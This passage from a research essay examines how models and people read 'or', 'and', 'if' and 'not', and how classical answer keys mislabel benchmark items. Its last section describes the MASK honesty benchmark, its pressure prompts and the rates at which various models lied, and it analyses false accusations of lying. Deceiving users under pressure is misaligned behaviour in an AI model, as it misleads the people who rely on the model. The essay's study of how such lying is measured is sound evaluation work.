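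However, the model may have classified the statements differently from the answer key. Candle wax is combustible and melts, and in the "and" version of the question the same model chose "ignites rapidly AND melts into liquid". If it classified both parts as true, then the "or" option it passed over had two true parts and the one it chose had exactly one. A model that did so and read "or" as exclusive would have given the same two answers.

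Two answers are too few to show that the model read "or" exclusively, and the second row of the table is evidence against it. A model with that reading should have had no trouble with a pair containing exactly one plausible part once it had the answer key's plausibility labels. But the example shows why a tester should sort items by the model's own beliefs. Junias and Pacheco collected the model's judgments of single parts, so they could check whether its errors are concentrated in items where it judged both parts of the right option plausible.

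The benchmark also includes "NEITHER … NOR" options, which deny an inclusive "or". If the "not both" reading were the only problem, models should find these easier than "or". Instead, Llama-3.1-8B fell to 13.9 percent, well below guessing, and Gemini 3 Flash to 39.9 percent. Asked where to buy a glass of wine, Llama-3.1-8B chose "NEITHER licensed restaurant NOR home kitchen". The format may be partly responsible, because "neither … nor" is a strange way to answer a question about where to buy something, and a model that looks for sensible places will pick the wrong option.

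The human comparison is too small to help answer this question. People got seven of ten "or" items right, which is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 35 to 93 percent. Some of their errors may come from the answer key, which counts sports arenas and train platforms as places where Sammy wouldn't find people.

The scores near 50 percent on Bürger and colleagues' "or" items also look more like the result of weak reasoning than of an exclusive reading. So do the weaker results of Bao and colleagues' probes on some of those items.

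### What GPT-5's probabilities rule out

No published test of the leading models of 2026 appears to isolate "or" statements whose two parts are both true. The closest evidence is on GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) asked the model to rate, from 0 to 100, the chances of various results in the 2020 US presidential election, including combinations such as "Trump wins Nevada or Biden wins Georgia". They ran the model 553 times, each time telling it to answer as a person with the age, gender, education and home state of a participant in an earlier human study.

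Rating "A or B" lower than one of its parts is incoherent on the inclusive reading. GPT-5 did this in 18.7 percent of its judgments, and people did it in 57.5 percent of theirs. When GPT-5 did it, it almost always rated "A or B" lower than only one of the parts.

Imannezhad and colleagues studied coherence, but their figures also give some evidence of how GPT-5 read "or". Suppose a model gives Trump a 0.9 chance of winning Missouri, 0.7 of winning Ohio and 0.65 of winning both. If it reads "or" inclusively, it should give "Missouri or Ohio" $0.9 + 0.7 - 0.65 = 0.95$. An exclusive reading should give $0.9 + 0.7 - 1.3 = 0.3$, and a conjunctive reading 0.65. The exclusive and conjunctive answers are both lower than the probability of winning either state alone.

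GPT-5 favoured one candidate in each state, so for any two states, one of the four possible "or" statements joins two results it considered likely. A model that reads "or" as exclusive should normally rate that statement as less likely than either result alone, which would affect roughly a quarter of all the "or" judgments. A model that reads "or" as "and" should do the same for nearly every statement. GPT-5 did this in about 0.1 percent of its judgments, so it can't have been using either reading consistently.

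The model's remaining errors don't seem to come from how it reads "or". Runs with larger errors on "or" also had larger errors on "and", with a correlation of 0.97, and a reading of "or" can't cause mistakes about "and". Among people, the correlation was close to zero.

People rated "A or B" below both of its parts in about 23 percent of judgments, and "A and B" above both of its parts in about 22 percent. Because the two rates are so similar, the "or" figure isn't evidence that people read "or" exclusively, even though it is close to what exclusive readers would produce.

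GPT-5 could still reject a statement like the Paris–Tokyo one. Imannezhad and colleagues asked questions about uncertain events ("What is the likelihood that …?"), and Noveck and colleagues found that people were far more willing to say yes to "or" in a question than to accept it in a statement. Current models also reason much better than the Llama and Qwen models of 2024, so if they reject "or" statements when both parts are true, an exclusive reading is a more likely explanation than it was for the older models.

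### Inferences that models do draw from "or"

An exclusive reading is plausible only if models have learned the kind of inference that produces it. Some of the evidence comes from Tsvilodub and colleagues' mystery-box experiments, which tested models from 2023 and earlier. In the scene described earlier, every open box holds only a yellow ball, and a character says that the mystery box contains a blue ball or a yellow ball. In a second version, one open box holds both a yellow ball and a blue ball. The mystery box matches one of the open boxes, so it certainly contains a yellow ball and may also contain a blue one.

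People accepted the sentence more often when blue was possible, which suggests that they wanted each part of the "or" sentence to be a real possibility. If they had mainly been objecting that "or" means "not both", they should have accepted it less often in that case, because only then might the box hold both colours. GPT-3.5, Llama-2-70B and two versions of Mixtral also accepted the sentence more often when blue was possible.

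Of those four results, only Llama-2-70B's deserves much weight, because the other three models would have been excluded from the original experiment. The experimenters excluded people who got fewer than 80 percent of the control items right. Llama-2-70B got 90 percent right, GPT-3.5 got 72, and the two Mixtral models got 75 and 53.

The study also didn't test the inference from "or" to "not both". The ordinary scalar implicature it tested was the inference from "it is possible" to "it is not certain". Llama-2-70B and one Mixtral model drew the inferences specific to "or" but not this one. If "not both" is an ordinary scalar implicature, as Grice's followers hold, these models probably wouldn't have drawn it either.

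Even small models learn some human conventions about "or" from text. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (Boguraev, Yao and Mahowald, 2026) looks at sentences that mention the same option twice. "She will go to France or Spain or Germany or France" sounds redundant, but not if she is choosing between philosophy in France or Spain and mathematics in Germany or France. When people filled in the last word of such sentences, 72 percent repeated the earlier option in a context that gave it two roles, compared with 28 percent in a context that didn't. Most of the models with more than about 400 million parameters followed the same pattern, although all were old and none had more than 7 billion.

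Boguraev and colleagues then copied the internal activations for one "France" or the other into an ambiguous sentence. The model's predictions shifted towards the subject that went with that "France", so the model had stored the two mentions differently. This is good evidence that models use context to interpret "or" phrases. But filling in a blank and judging truth are different tasks, and a model could do well at one and badly at the other.

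A model might also arrive at "not both" without copying it from human writing. In *Learning the meanings of function words from grounded language*, Portelance, Frank and Jurafsky (2024) trained networks to answer questions about pictures of coloured blocks, using data in which "or" was always inclusive. The networks learned "and" and "or" without any built-in logic. Portelance and colleagues also report early evidence that the networks took alternative expressions into account, as Grice's listener does when inferring "not both".

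They also found that a word's frequency in the training data affected how hard it was to learn. Children hear "and" much more often than "or". If the same is true of language models' training text, frequency rather than pragmatics could explain part of the gap between the models' "and" and "or" scores.

A model can also give human-like answers without reaching them the way people do. Tanaka, Matsuoka and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of the Neglect-Zero Effect in Large Language Models*, tested this with "Each circle is red or blue", which suggests that there are circles of both colours. One theory is that people overlook cases where a category is empty, such as when all the circles are red. This would also explain why "Fewer than three circles are red" suggests that at least one is.

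Tanaka and colleagues first gave a model a choice in which the only acceptable picture for the "or" sentence had circles of a single colour. They then showed it the "fewer than three" sentence with a picture containing no red circles. If the same habit produces both inferences, considering an empty category first should make the model more likely to accept the second picture. An earlier experiment found this effect in people. The Gemma 3 models and GPT-5 nano mostly didn't show it. The largest Gemma 3 model and Llama 4 Scout were somewhat sensitive to empty categories, but not in the way people were.

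A similar method would work for the "not both" reading of "or". A tester could make a model accept one "or" sentence whose two parts are both true, then see whether it accepts the next. In experiments by Bade and colleagues, people's readings of "or" shifted with feedback. If a model shifts as easily, it probably read "or" differently, while a model that can't combine two facts should keep making mistakes.

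Models may also be more literal than people. Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that some of the 25 models they tested followed the logic of "if" perfectly but missed the additional meaning people infer from it. Models that treated "or" the same way would read it as exclusive less often than people do.

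### When people find the items hard too

Researchers have already had this argument about another test. Dentella and colleagues (2024) tested language models on English statements they called minimally complex, and reported that the models understood them less well than people did. Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) replied in *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* that the statements aren't simple and that many of the supposed errors are reasonable inferences.

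In one item, written partly in the passive, Cleo kissed Alice and Mary kissed both of them. The question is, "In this context, was Mary kissed?" The required answer is "No", because the text doesn't mention anyone kissing Mary. But people who kiss someone often get kissed back, and "in this context" seems to be a cue to consider the situation. In 40 percent of the items, the question was about kissing, hugging or greeting, which people usually do to each other.

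Goldberg and colleagues gave the items to 120 people. Those who could look back at the statement while answering got 85.2 percent right, close to the 90 percent that Dentella and colleagues had reported, while those who couldn't got 73.0 percent. Among the models, Falcon-180B-Chat scored 76 percent, GPT-4 81 percent and o1, a newer OpenAI model, 100 percent.

Goldberg and colleagues consider the version in which people could not reread the statement more natural, and conclude that these models beat people. That comparison seems to favor the models, because a model still has the whole statement in its input when it reaches the question, which is more like being able to reread it. Compared with people who could reread, Falcon and GPT-4 did worse and only o1 did better.

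The distribution of the errors supports their argument better than the averages do. People did worse on the items about kissing, hugging and greeting, with or without rereading, and so did Bard and Gemini, the weakest models. Llama-2-70B was also less certain on those items. A pragmatic explanation predicts that errors will be concentrated in the items that invite the inference, which is also the reason for sorting "or" errors by the number of true parts. A journal version, *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* (2026), likewise attributes the pattern to a pragmatic sensitivity that people and models share.

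But the pattern doesn't prove it. A reader who mixes up who kissed whom might also make more errors on these items, because the mistaken version is just as believable. Goldberg and colleagues quote a model that answered "Yes" to the question about Mary, and they consider its justification sound. The model's explanation repeats that Mary was involved in kissing but never mentions anyone kissing her back, so it reads more like confusion than a sensible inference.

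Two of their other results are useful for testing "or". When they compared the probabilities that Llama-2-70B assigned to the required answer and its opposite, instead of asking for a verdict, the required answer was more probable on every item. A model can therefore have a literal interpretation available even when its stated answer doesn't reflect it. When they asked GPT-4o to rate how grammatical some sentences were, its ratings depended on whose standard the prompt specified. It matched the textbook verdict on five of seven difficult sentences when told to answer as professional linguists would. This suggests that a model can apply more than one standard to the same sentence, and giving it a definition of "or" relies on that ability.

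Nobody seems to have compared people and models on the same both-true "or" items under the same conditions. On the kissing items, o1, the strongest model, gave the literal answer every time, while people often didn't. If "or" works the same way, the newest models will make few errors on both-true items in a test, however they interpret "or" in conversation.

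## Do "and", "if" and "not" raise the same problem?

Classical logic assigns a compound statement a label of true or false based only on whether its parts are true or false. With "or", the label conflicts with ordinary judgment mainly when both parts are true. "And", "if" and "not" also have truth tables, so we can check them the same way, by finding the combinations where people disagree with the label.

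### "And" and the order of events

In classical logic, "A and B" is true when both parts are true, regardless of their order, and false otherwise. People almost always accept this truth table when the parts are plain facts. Baratgin, Politzer and colleagues (2018), in *The Psychology of Uncertainty and Three-Valued Truth Tables*, showed students coloured chips of different shapes and asked whether sentences like "The chip is square and black" were true, false or neither. In a French group and a Japanese group, 98 percent followed the classical table.

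The order of clauses joined by "and" matters when they describe a series of events. "They married and had a child" and "They had a child and married" get the same truth label under classical logic, but most people take them to describe events in a different order. Skovgaard-Olsen, Kellen and colleagues explain in *Relevance differently affects the truth, acceptability, and probability evaluations* that Grice kept the logician's "and" as the literal meaning and attributed the suggestions of order and cause to implicature.

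Both parts of "Napoleon lost at Waterloo and went into exile on Elba" are true, so the sentence is true under a classical answer key. But his exile on Elba came before Waterloo, and the British sent him to Saint Helena afterward. A history teacher would probably mark the sentence wrong, and a model's rejection of it may reflect more knowledge of history than acceptance would.

"Paris is in France and Tokyo is in Japan" does not have this problem. Both facts hold at the same time and neither caused the other, so there is no order to get wrong. The same is true of facts about chemical symbols, classes of animals and the meanings of Spanish words, which make up much of Bürger and colleagues' collection.

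Whether "and" suggests a cause also depends on the order of the parts it joins. In *Coherence, not conditional meaning, accounts for the relevance effect* (2023), Bourlier, Jacquet and colleagues had 50 French speakers choose between two paraphrases of a sentence, one with "as a result" added and one with "despite this". When an "and" sentence gave a cause and then its effect, as in "Bill dropped the vase and it broke", people chose "as a result" 87 times out of 100. When the second part explained the first, as in "The vase is broken and someone dropped it", they chose it 43 times and accepted neither paraphrase 46 times.

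That experiment measured how people understand the sentences but didn't test whether they would call them false. Skovgaard-Olsen and colleagues also asked about truth. In one of their stories, Scott comes in freezing from the snow and takes a bath. "Scott turns on the warm water" is a reason to expect that he will be warm soon, while "Scott's friends are roughly the same age as him" isn't. Having such a link between the parts of a sentence strongly affected how acceptable and probable people found it, but hardly affected whether they called it true. This held for "and", "but", "therefore" and "if".

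A missing link between the parts of an "and" sentence therefore doesn't seem to make its label wrong. A wrong order could be a more serious problem, because the Napoleon sentence reverses two events.

### "If" when the "if" part is false

The classical version of "if", called the material conditional, makes "if A, then C" false when A is true and C is false, and true otherwise. It therefore means the same as "not A, or C". On this rule, "If Paris is in Spain, then Tokyo is in Brazil" is true because Paris isn't in Spain.

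| "If" part | "Then" part | Material conditional | Three-valued table | "If and only if" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | false | false |
| false | true | **true** | **neither** | **false** |
| false | false | **true** | **neither** | true |

The psychologist Peter Wason noticed in 1966 that people often judge "if" sentences by something like the three-valued table, treating cases where the "if" part is false as irrelevant. Psychologists came to call this table "defective" because they assumed people were trying to use the material conditional and failing.

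An experiment in Nakamura and Kawaguchi (2016), *People Like Logical Truth*, shows how strong the pattern is. In it, 29 Japanese students with no training in logic judged "if" sentences about cards with a letter on the left and a number on the right, for example that if the letter is L, the number is 4. The instructions were to think logically and take as much time as they needed. The table gives their answers in percent.

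| The card shows | "True" | "False" | "Neither" |
|---|---|---|---|
| L and 4 | 97.7 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| L and 7 | 0.0 | 95.4 | 4.6 |
| K and 4 | 4.1 | 23.4 | 72.5 |
| K and 7 | 6.9 | 20.1 | 73.0 |

Hardly anyone chose "true", the classical label for both K cards. Offering "neither" as an answer may have encouraged people to use it, but Baratgin and colleagues cite older studies in which people called such cases irrelevant without prompting.

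The same students also judged "Not-L or 4", which is logically equivalent to the "if" sentence. They called it true 96 percent of the time for K and 4, and 72 percent of the time for K and 7. So they could apply the classical table to the "or" sentence but didn't apply it to the "if" sentence.

The students' answers also differ from what an exclusive reading of "or" would predict. They accepted "Not-L or 4" more often for the card with K and 4, which makes both parts true, than for the cards that made only one part true. The study had only 29 participants and used a very artificial sentence, so it doesn't outweigh the larger studies of "or", but it's another sign of how much the materials affect the results.

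The mathematician Bruno de Finetti had a way of making sense of the "neither" answers long before psychologists collected them. He compared a conditional to a bet that the bookmaker calls off if the "if" part turns out to be false. Gilio and Sanfilippo (2023), in *Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals*, work out what such a bet is worth. Suppose a ticket costs $x$. It pays 1 if A and C are both true, pays nothing if A is true and C is false, and refunds $x$ if A is false. The price is fair if it equals the average payout:

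$$x = P(A \wedge C) + x\,P(\neg A).$$

As long as A has some chance of being true, solving for $x$ gives

$$x = \frac{P(A \wedge C)}{P(A)} = P(C \mid A),$$

the probability of C given A. People's estimates of how probable an "if" sentence is generally follow this quantity too.

The material conditional gives very different probabilities from the ordinary reading of "if". *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang, 2024) uses the example of a fair coin. "If someone flips it, it will land heads" has a probability of one half, however unlikely a flip is. But if the chance of a flip is only 10 percent, the material conditional has a probability of $1 - 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.95$, because it is true whenever nobody flips the coin. A consistency check that used the material conditional would count a model's sensible answer of 0.5 as an error of 0.45.

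Holliday and colleagues report that philosophers, linguists and logicians almost universally reject the material conditional as an account of the English "if". Grice was an exception, and hoped to explain the difference between the two by implicature. Researchers who test people and models still often use the material conditional, and Holliday and colleagues name a 2024 benchmark that counts it as correct reasoning. The classical label for "if" is therefore much harder to defend than the one for "or", since many still defend the inclusive "or".

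Replacing the key with the three-valued table wouldn't solve the problem. When Baratgin and colleagues gave 58 Japanese students an "if" sentence about chips, 38 percent produced that table, 22 percent treated "if" as "and", and 31 percent gave one of two versions of "if and only if". Only 3 percent followed the material conditional. There is also a technical obstacle, because none of the four three-valued logics that Gilio and Sanfilippo examined for joining conditionals with "and" and "or" kept all the basic properties of logic and probability.

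Many "if" statements could have doubtful labels. Suppose a tester joins independent statements with "if" and wants half of the results to be classically true. One way is to make the "if" part true with probability $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.707$ and the "then" part true with probability 0.293. The "if" part is false in 29.3 percent of all items, which is 59 percent of the items labelled "true". By comparison, only about 8.6 percent of the "or" items in Marks and Tegmark's city pairs have two true parts.

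An "if" sentence can sound wrong even when both parts are true, as in Bourlier and colleagues' example "If bats have wings, Paris is in France". One view is that a link between the parts is part of what "if" means, which would make the sentence false. Bourlier and colleagues argue that people look for a connection between any two statements they hear together. Their participants mostly found the same connections with "if", with "and" and with no connective. A link also affects models' judgments, though less systematically than people's. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) found that both the link and the probability affected how acceptable Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models rated "if" sentences, but the effect varied with the model and the prompt.

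### "If" heard as "only if"

A child who hears "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you five dollars" expects no money without mowing the lawn. Linguists call this strengthening of "if" to "if and only if" conditional perfection. It doesn't happen with every "if". For example, "If you're hungry, there's pizza in the oven" doesn't suggest that there's no pizza if you aren't hungry. Such sentences are called biscuit conditionals, after J. L. Austin's example about biscuits on a sideboard.

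Morosi and colleagues compared the two kinds in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish, with 313 people and 25 models. In one item, Mary said that Paul would get 50 euros if he mowed the lawn, but nobody mowed it. The question was whether, based on what Mary said, Paul got the money. In another, John wasn't hungry, and Mary said that there was pizza in the oven if he was. The question was whether there was pizza in the oven.

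On average, people answered "no", the "only if" reading, to more than 88 percent of the standard items. They were much less sure about the biscuit items, and answered "yes" to only 57 percent.

The models mostly applied one rule to everything. Twelve of them, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, kept to the truth table and added neither inference. Eight others treated every "if" as "only if". Llama 3.3 70B, one of the eight, got 97.2 percent of the standard items right but only 16.7 percent of the biscuit items. Its high score on the standard items is therefore weak evidence that it understands context. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 11.1 percent of the standard items and 2.8 percent of the biscuit items right.

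The low scores of the twelve aren't evidence of bad logic. Mary didn't say what happens if Paul leaves the lawn alone, so the strictly logical answer is "you can't tell". The scoring gave credit only for "no" about the money and "yes" about the pizza.

The study also asked about the "then" part rather than whether Mary's whole sentence was true. Perfection changes the label of a whole conditional only when the "if" part is false and the "then" part is true. If Paul gets the 50 euros without mowing, Mary's sentence is true as a material conditional but false when read as "only if".

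People tend to read "if" as "if and only if" (conditional perfection), but they don't always do so. In the German experiments in *Semantics Processing of Conditional Connectives*, people rated how well one could infer A from "if A, then C" and C. This inference is valid only if "if" means "if and only if". With the ordinary word *wenn*, they rated it fairly highly, but lower than inferring C from the same conditional and A.

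### Arguments whose logic is in dispute

A benchmark can also ask whether a conclusion follows from some premises, rather than whether a sentence is true. Holliday and colleagues did this with 29 models from 2024 and earlier. The material conditional makes some strange arguments valid, such as inferring "If the match is struck and has been soaked in water, it will light" from "If the match is struck, it will light." People reject this inference, and so did most of the models. An answer key based on the material conditional would have marked those models wrong.

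Other cases are harder because the experts disagree. Everyone infers "C" from "if A, then C" and "A", at least when A and C are simple statements. The philosopher Vann McGee argued in 1985 that this rule can fail when C itself contains an "if". In a tournament with three basketball teams left, the Lakers might have an 80 percent chance of winning, the Warriors 15 percent and the Celtics 5 percent. The statement "If the Warriors don't win, then if the Lakers don't win, the Celtics will" is then certain, and the Warriors are 85 percent likely not to win. But the conclusion, "If the Lakers don't win, the Celtics will", has a probability of only 5/20, or 25 percent.

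The models that did best on the undisputed arguments all accepted this one when they had to answer immediately. Reasoning step by step helped a lot, but most of the best models still accepted the argument surprisingly often.

Words like "must" and "might" cause similar trouble. Suppose nobody knows whether the dog Fido is inside or outside. It seems right to say that if he isn't inside, he must be outside, and also that it's not the case that he must be outside. By modus tollens, it would follow that Fido is inside, which nobody is entitled to conclude. Some theorists think that modus tollens fails here, and others that "must" is interpreted differently in the two premises.

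A tester can sometimes find an error without deciding which theory is correct. Several models accepted arguments of this form with "not must" but rejected them with "might not", while agreeing that the two phrases are equivalent. As long as the words keep the same meaning, those answers contradict each other on any theory. The method needs a truth label only for the equivalence, not for the disputed argument.

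*RULEBREAKERS* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2024) reverses the usual problem, because its answer key follows ordinary judgment and penalizes models that follow formal logic. It contains 25,600 short arguments in matching pairs. In one argument, the premises are that Anne is either in Stockholm or somewhere in Sweden, and that she is not in Sweden. Formal logic allows the conclusion that she is in Stockholm, but anyone who knows that Stockholm is in Sweden will reject it. The paired argument replaces Sweden with a country such as Germany, which makes the conclusion acceptable. Half of the arguments use "if" instead of "or".

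A model earned credit for a pair only if it rejected the bad conclusion and accepted the good one, so guessing would score 25 percent. Llama-3-8B did best, with 60.9 percent. Phi-3-mini scored 20.8 percent, and both Gemma-2-27B (7.1 percent) and GPT-4o scored lower. Gemma and GPT-4o accepted every good conclusion but also most of the bad ones. Chan and colleagues had removed cities that any of the models failed to place, so ignorance of geography doesn't explain these results.

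The wording of the questions makes these scores hard to interpret. In some prompts, the model had to say whether the premises "entail" the conclusion, or whether one could "deduce" it. A logician would say yes, because the premises about Stockholm contradict each other once the geography is added, and in classical logic contradictory premises entail every conclusion. A model that answers "yes" may be applying this textbook standard, which seems to fit the wording of the question.

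Some evidence suggests that the models distinguished between the two kinds of argument. All six open models were less confident on average when they accepted a bad conclusion than when they accepted a good one (77 versus 90 percent for Llama-3-8B). Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, extend their argument to automated fact-checking, where a logically sound conclusion can still mislead.

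### "Not" combined with "or"

On its own, "not" is the safest of the connectives. All 54 French speakers whom Baratgin and colleagues tested followed the classical table for sentences like "The chip is not square". Models can process "not" badly, as Poulis and colleagues found with their truth probe, but then the error is in the model or the probe, and the label is still correct.

Combining "not" with "or" is less safe, because a reader has to decide how much of the sentence "not" applies to, which linguists call its scope. English speakers normally understand "Marie Curie didn't win a Nobel Prize in physics or medicine" to mean that she won neither, which is false because she won the physics prize in 1903.

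The word-for-word Japanese translation, with *ka* for "or", normally means that she didn't win the prize in physics or didn't win the prize in medicine. That is true, because she never won the prize in medicine. The English sentence is false, even though the translation uses the usual counterpart of every word. To say "neither" in Japanese, a translator would use a different construction, *mo … mo*. Szabolcsi observed the same difference in Hungarian, Russian, Italian and French.

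The table shows how the label depends on the scope. A stands for winning the physics prize and B for winning the medicine prize.

| A | B | English: neither | Japanese: at least one is missing | Japanese, with "not both" added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | false | false |
| true | false | false | **true** | **true** |
| false | true | false | **true** | **true** |
| false | false | true | true | **false** |

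The last column applies to a listener who also infers that only one of the prizes is missing. In English, listeners normally don't infer "not both" from "or" when it follows "not". The inference returns with the Japanese scope, because "or" then joins two negative statements that can both be true.

A set of such sentences might have the same proportions as the city pairs, with exactly one part true in 41.4 percent of items and neither true in half. If someone translated the set word for word into Japanese and kept the English labels, 41.4 percent of the labels would be wrong for Japanese readers who take "or" inclusively, and 91.4 percent would be wrong for those who add "not both".

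In English, the scope of "not" can also be ambiguous when "or" joins whole clauses. "It is not the case that Paris is in France or Tokyo is in Japan" is false if "not" covers both clauses. But a reader could take it as "Either Paris isn't in France, or Tokyo is in Japan", which is true. So if a negation test uses this sentence, a model that accepts it isn't necessarily reading "or" exclusively. Putting "either" straight after "that" makes the intended scope much clearer.

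### "Not" with plurals

Adding "not" to a simple statement usually reverses its truth value, so benchmark designers can label negated items by flipping the original labels. This works for "Paris is in France" but fails for "The patients improved" when only some of them did, because adults often accept neither that sentence nor its negation.

The small models that Nakshbandi and colleagues tested chose "neither" in 40 percent of cases for the positive sentence but only 8 percent for the negated one, which they called false in 84 percent. Confusion about the numbers can't explain this, since the same models were almost perfect on "All the patients improved" and "Not all the patients improved".

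When the models wrote out their reasoning, 92 percent of the explanations for calling the positive sentence false restated it as a claim about all members of the group. For the negated sentence, 48 percent restated it as a claim about none of them. The prompt mentioned "all", "some" and "none", which may have encouraged these restatements. The models had therefore often correctly worked out what would make each sentence true, but then treated "not true" as "false". Reasoning step by step raised the share of cases in which they called both sentences false from 38 to 55 percent.

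The models also accepted some exceptions, as people do. They accepted the positive sentence 25 percent of the time when all but one member of the group fitted the description, compared with 6 percent when only one did. They accepted exceptions more often for actions, as in "The dogs barked", than for properties such as colour.

A benchmark that labelled "The patients improved" false and then flipped the label for the negation would count "The patients didn't improve" as true. The models would mostly be marked wrong on the negated sentence, even though they were right not to accept it.

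### Which classical labels misfire worst?

Baratgin and colleagues recorded each participant's answers for every combination of true and false parts, so their data show how many people follow the whole classical truth table for each connective.

| Connective | People who follow the classical table | Where the label and ordinary judgment part |
|---|---|---|
| "not" | 100% | plurals and sentences with "or" |
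| "and" | 98% | events in the wrong order |
| "or", with "(or both)" added | 73% | some people want both parts to be true |
| "if" | 3% | whenever the "if" part is false |

The groups of students differed, but not by enough to explain gaps this large. The figure for "or" needs careful interpretation because the sentence included "(or both)". Nobody in that experiment read "or" exclusively, so the addition prevented that reading. Of the 27 people who departed from the classical truth table, 26 rejected the sentence in at least one case where exactly one part was true. Without "(or both)", there would probably also have been some disagreement about cases where both parts were true.

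On their own, the connectives therefore rank, from safest to worst, as "not", "and", "or" and "if". "Not" combined with "or" or with a plural belongs between "or" and "if". A mistake about scope can spoil more labels than the material conditional does, but rewording with "neither … nor" or "none of the patients" removes the ambiguity. No such small rewording fixes "if", and the experts who reject its classical truth table haven't agreed on a replacement.

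## Can an unexpected reading make an honest model look dishonest?

A model that disagrees with the answer key about "or" loses marks for accuracy. A tester who accuses it of dishonesty has to show that it said something it didn't believe. MASK, the honesty benchmark by Ren and colleagues, does this by comparing the model's answers with each other instead of with the key. This protects a model whose reading of "or" is unusual but stable, though a model whose reading changes from one prompt to the next can still look dishonest.

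### How MASK decides that a model lied

Each item starts from a proposition, a simple statement with one thing left open, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 percent. On the public leaderboard for the test, Scale Labs' *MASK*, the procedure for a yes-or-no proposition goes like this:

1. Ask the model a neutral question, such as whether living woolly mammoths can be found in the San Diego Zoo. Ask it three times. If the answers vary, the model has no stable belief.
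2. Ask two related questions. If those answers fit the first ones, treat the shared answer as the model's belief.
3. Give the model a prompt that makes a false statement tempting, for example a request for a press statement that the truth would spoil.
4. Have a second language model, the judge, work out which way each reply settles the proposition. If the belief and the pressured statement differ, count a lie.

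The test has 1,500 items, of which 1,000 are public and 500 are private so that developers can't train on them. People wrote the pressure prompts, which fall into six categories.

| Category | What the model has to resist | Share of private items |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts | misreporting a widely documented fact | 20.6% |
| Situation-provided facts | hiding a fact that its instructions supplied | 27% |
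| Doubling down | repeating a falsehood it has already told | 11% |
| Fabricated statistics | inventing or altering figures | 8.4% |
| Continuations | continuing a draft that contains falsehoods | 20.6% |
| Disinformation | writing misinformation on request | 12.4% |

Ren and colleagues ran the test on 30 models in early 2025. The models lied on 13 to 63 percent of items, with Grok 2 lying the most. GPT-4o lied on 44.5 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 26.6 percent. Models trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but also to lie more often (a correlation of −0.60 between computing power and honesty).

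The usual honesty score is the share of items on which the model did not lie. It gives full credit when a model is evasive or has no stable belief, which makes weak models look good. Llama 3.2 1B, a tiny model, lied on only 13.1 percent of items and so scored 86.9, well above Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 73.4. But it was explicitly honest on only 13.9 percent, compared with 47.6 percent for Claude. Ren and colleagues checked whether this explains why larger models scored worse. When they left out the items without a stable belief, the trend weakened but didn't disappear.

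Scores have risen a lot since then. Scores on Scale Labs' leaderboard range from about 42 to 96, with Claude Sonnet 4 at 95.3 when it reasons before answering. The web page *Honesty & Hallucinations* gives Anthropic's April 2026 figures as 95.4 percent for Claude Mythos Preview and 90.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Progress hasn't been steady, though. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September, reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest on MASK than the Claude models released since Mythos Preview. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview of one researcher's results, reports that most of seven newer models fit the old trend or fall below it, while two are far more honest than their computing power would predict.

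The ambiguity of "or" probably has little effect on any of these scores, because the design calls for simple propositions. A question about mammoths in a zoo, for example, contains no "or". Errors by the judge are a more obvious worry. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, and their verdicts on lying matched the automatic judge's 86.4 percent of the time.

A compound statement could still appear in the items with situation-provided facts, which make up 274 of the 1,000 public items. Their instructions give the truth, so the testers don't ask what the model believes. Suppose members are promised "free delivery or a discount" in the instructions, and the model tells a customer that she can't have both. If the item's author read the "or" as allowing both, the reply looks like a lie told to save the company money, and the testers have no belief question to reveal the misunderstanding.

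### When the reading changes between prompts

Suppose a version of MASK used compound propositions, and the model knows that a factory failed its safety inspections in both March and June. In the neutral prompt, the tester asks, "Did the factory fail its inspection in March or June?" and the model says yes. In the pressure prompt, the factory's press office asks the model to check a draft containing the sentence "The factory failed its inspection in March or June." The model replies that the sentence is wrong. The evaluation records the belief as "true" and the statement as "false", so it scores the reply as a lie, apparently told to protect the factory.

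But the model may have read the "or" in the draft as exclusive. Its beliefs about March and June never changed. Its full reply might have been "No, it failed both times", which is worse for the factory than the draft. A reader would see that this isn't a cover-up, but a judge that has to reduce the reply to "true" or "false" could miss it.

The table shows what happens to a both-true item under each combination of readings, if the model always says what it thinks.

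| Reading in the neutral prompt | Reading under pressure | Belief recorded | Statement recorded | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inclusive | inclusive | true | true | accurate, honest |
| exclusive | exclusive | false | false | inaccurate, honest |
| inclusive | exclusive | true | false | accurate, **lying** |
| exclusive | inclusive | false | true | inaccurate, **lying** |

A model that consistently reads "or" as exclusive contradicts the answer key but stays consistent with its own beliefs, so its answer does not count as lying under MASK's method. In the last row, the model is marked as lying even though its statement is true according to the key.

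How often this would happen depends on whether the reading changes at random or along with the prompt. Suppose that a model reads "or" as exclusive with probability $e$ each time, independently. If the tester asks about its belief only once, belief and statement differ with probability $2e(1-e)$, which can reach one half. MASK's rule that three neutral answers must agree helps a lot. A false accusation then requires three inclusive readings followed by an exclusive one, or the reverse:

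$$(1-e)^3e + e^3(1-e) = e(1-e)\,[1 - 2e(1-e)].$$

This is at most 1/8, reached at $e = 1/2$. If both-true items made up about 8.6 percent of the total, as in Marks and Tegmark's city pairs, random wavering would add at most 1.1 percentage points to the lying rate. It would also leave the model without a stable belief on up to three quarters of the both-true items, and items without a stable belief count in the model's favour.

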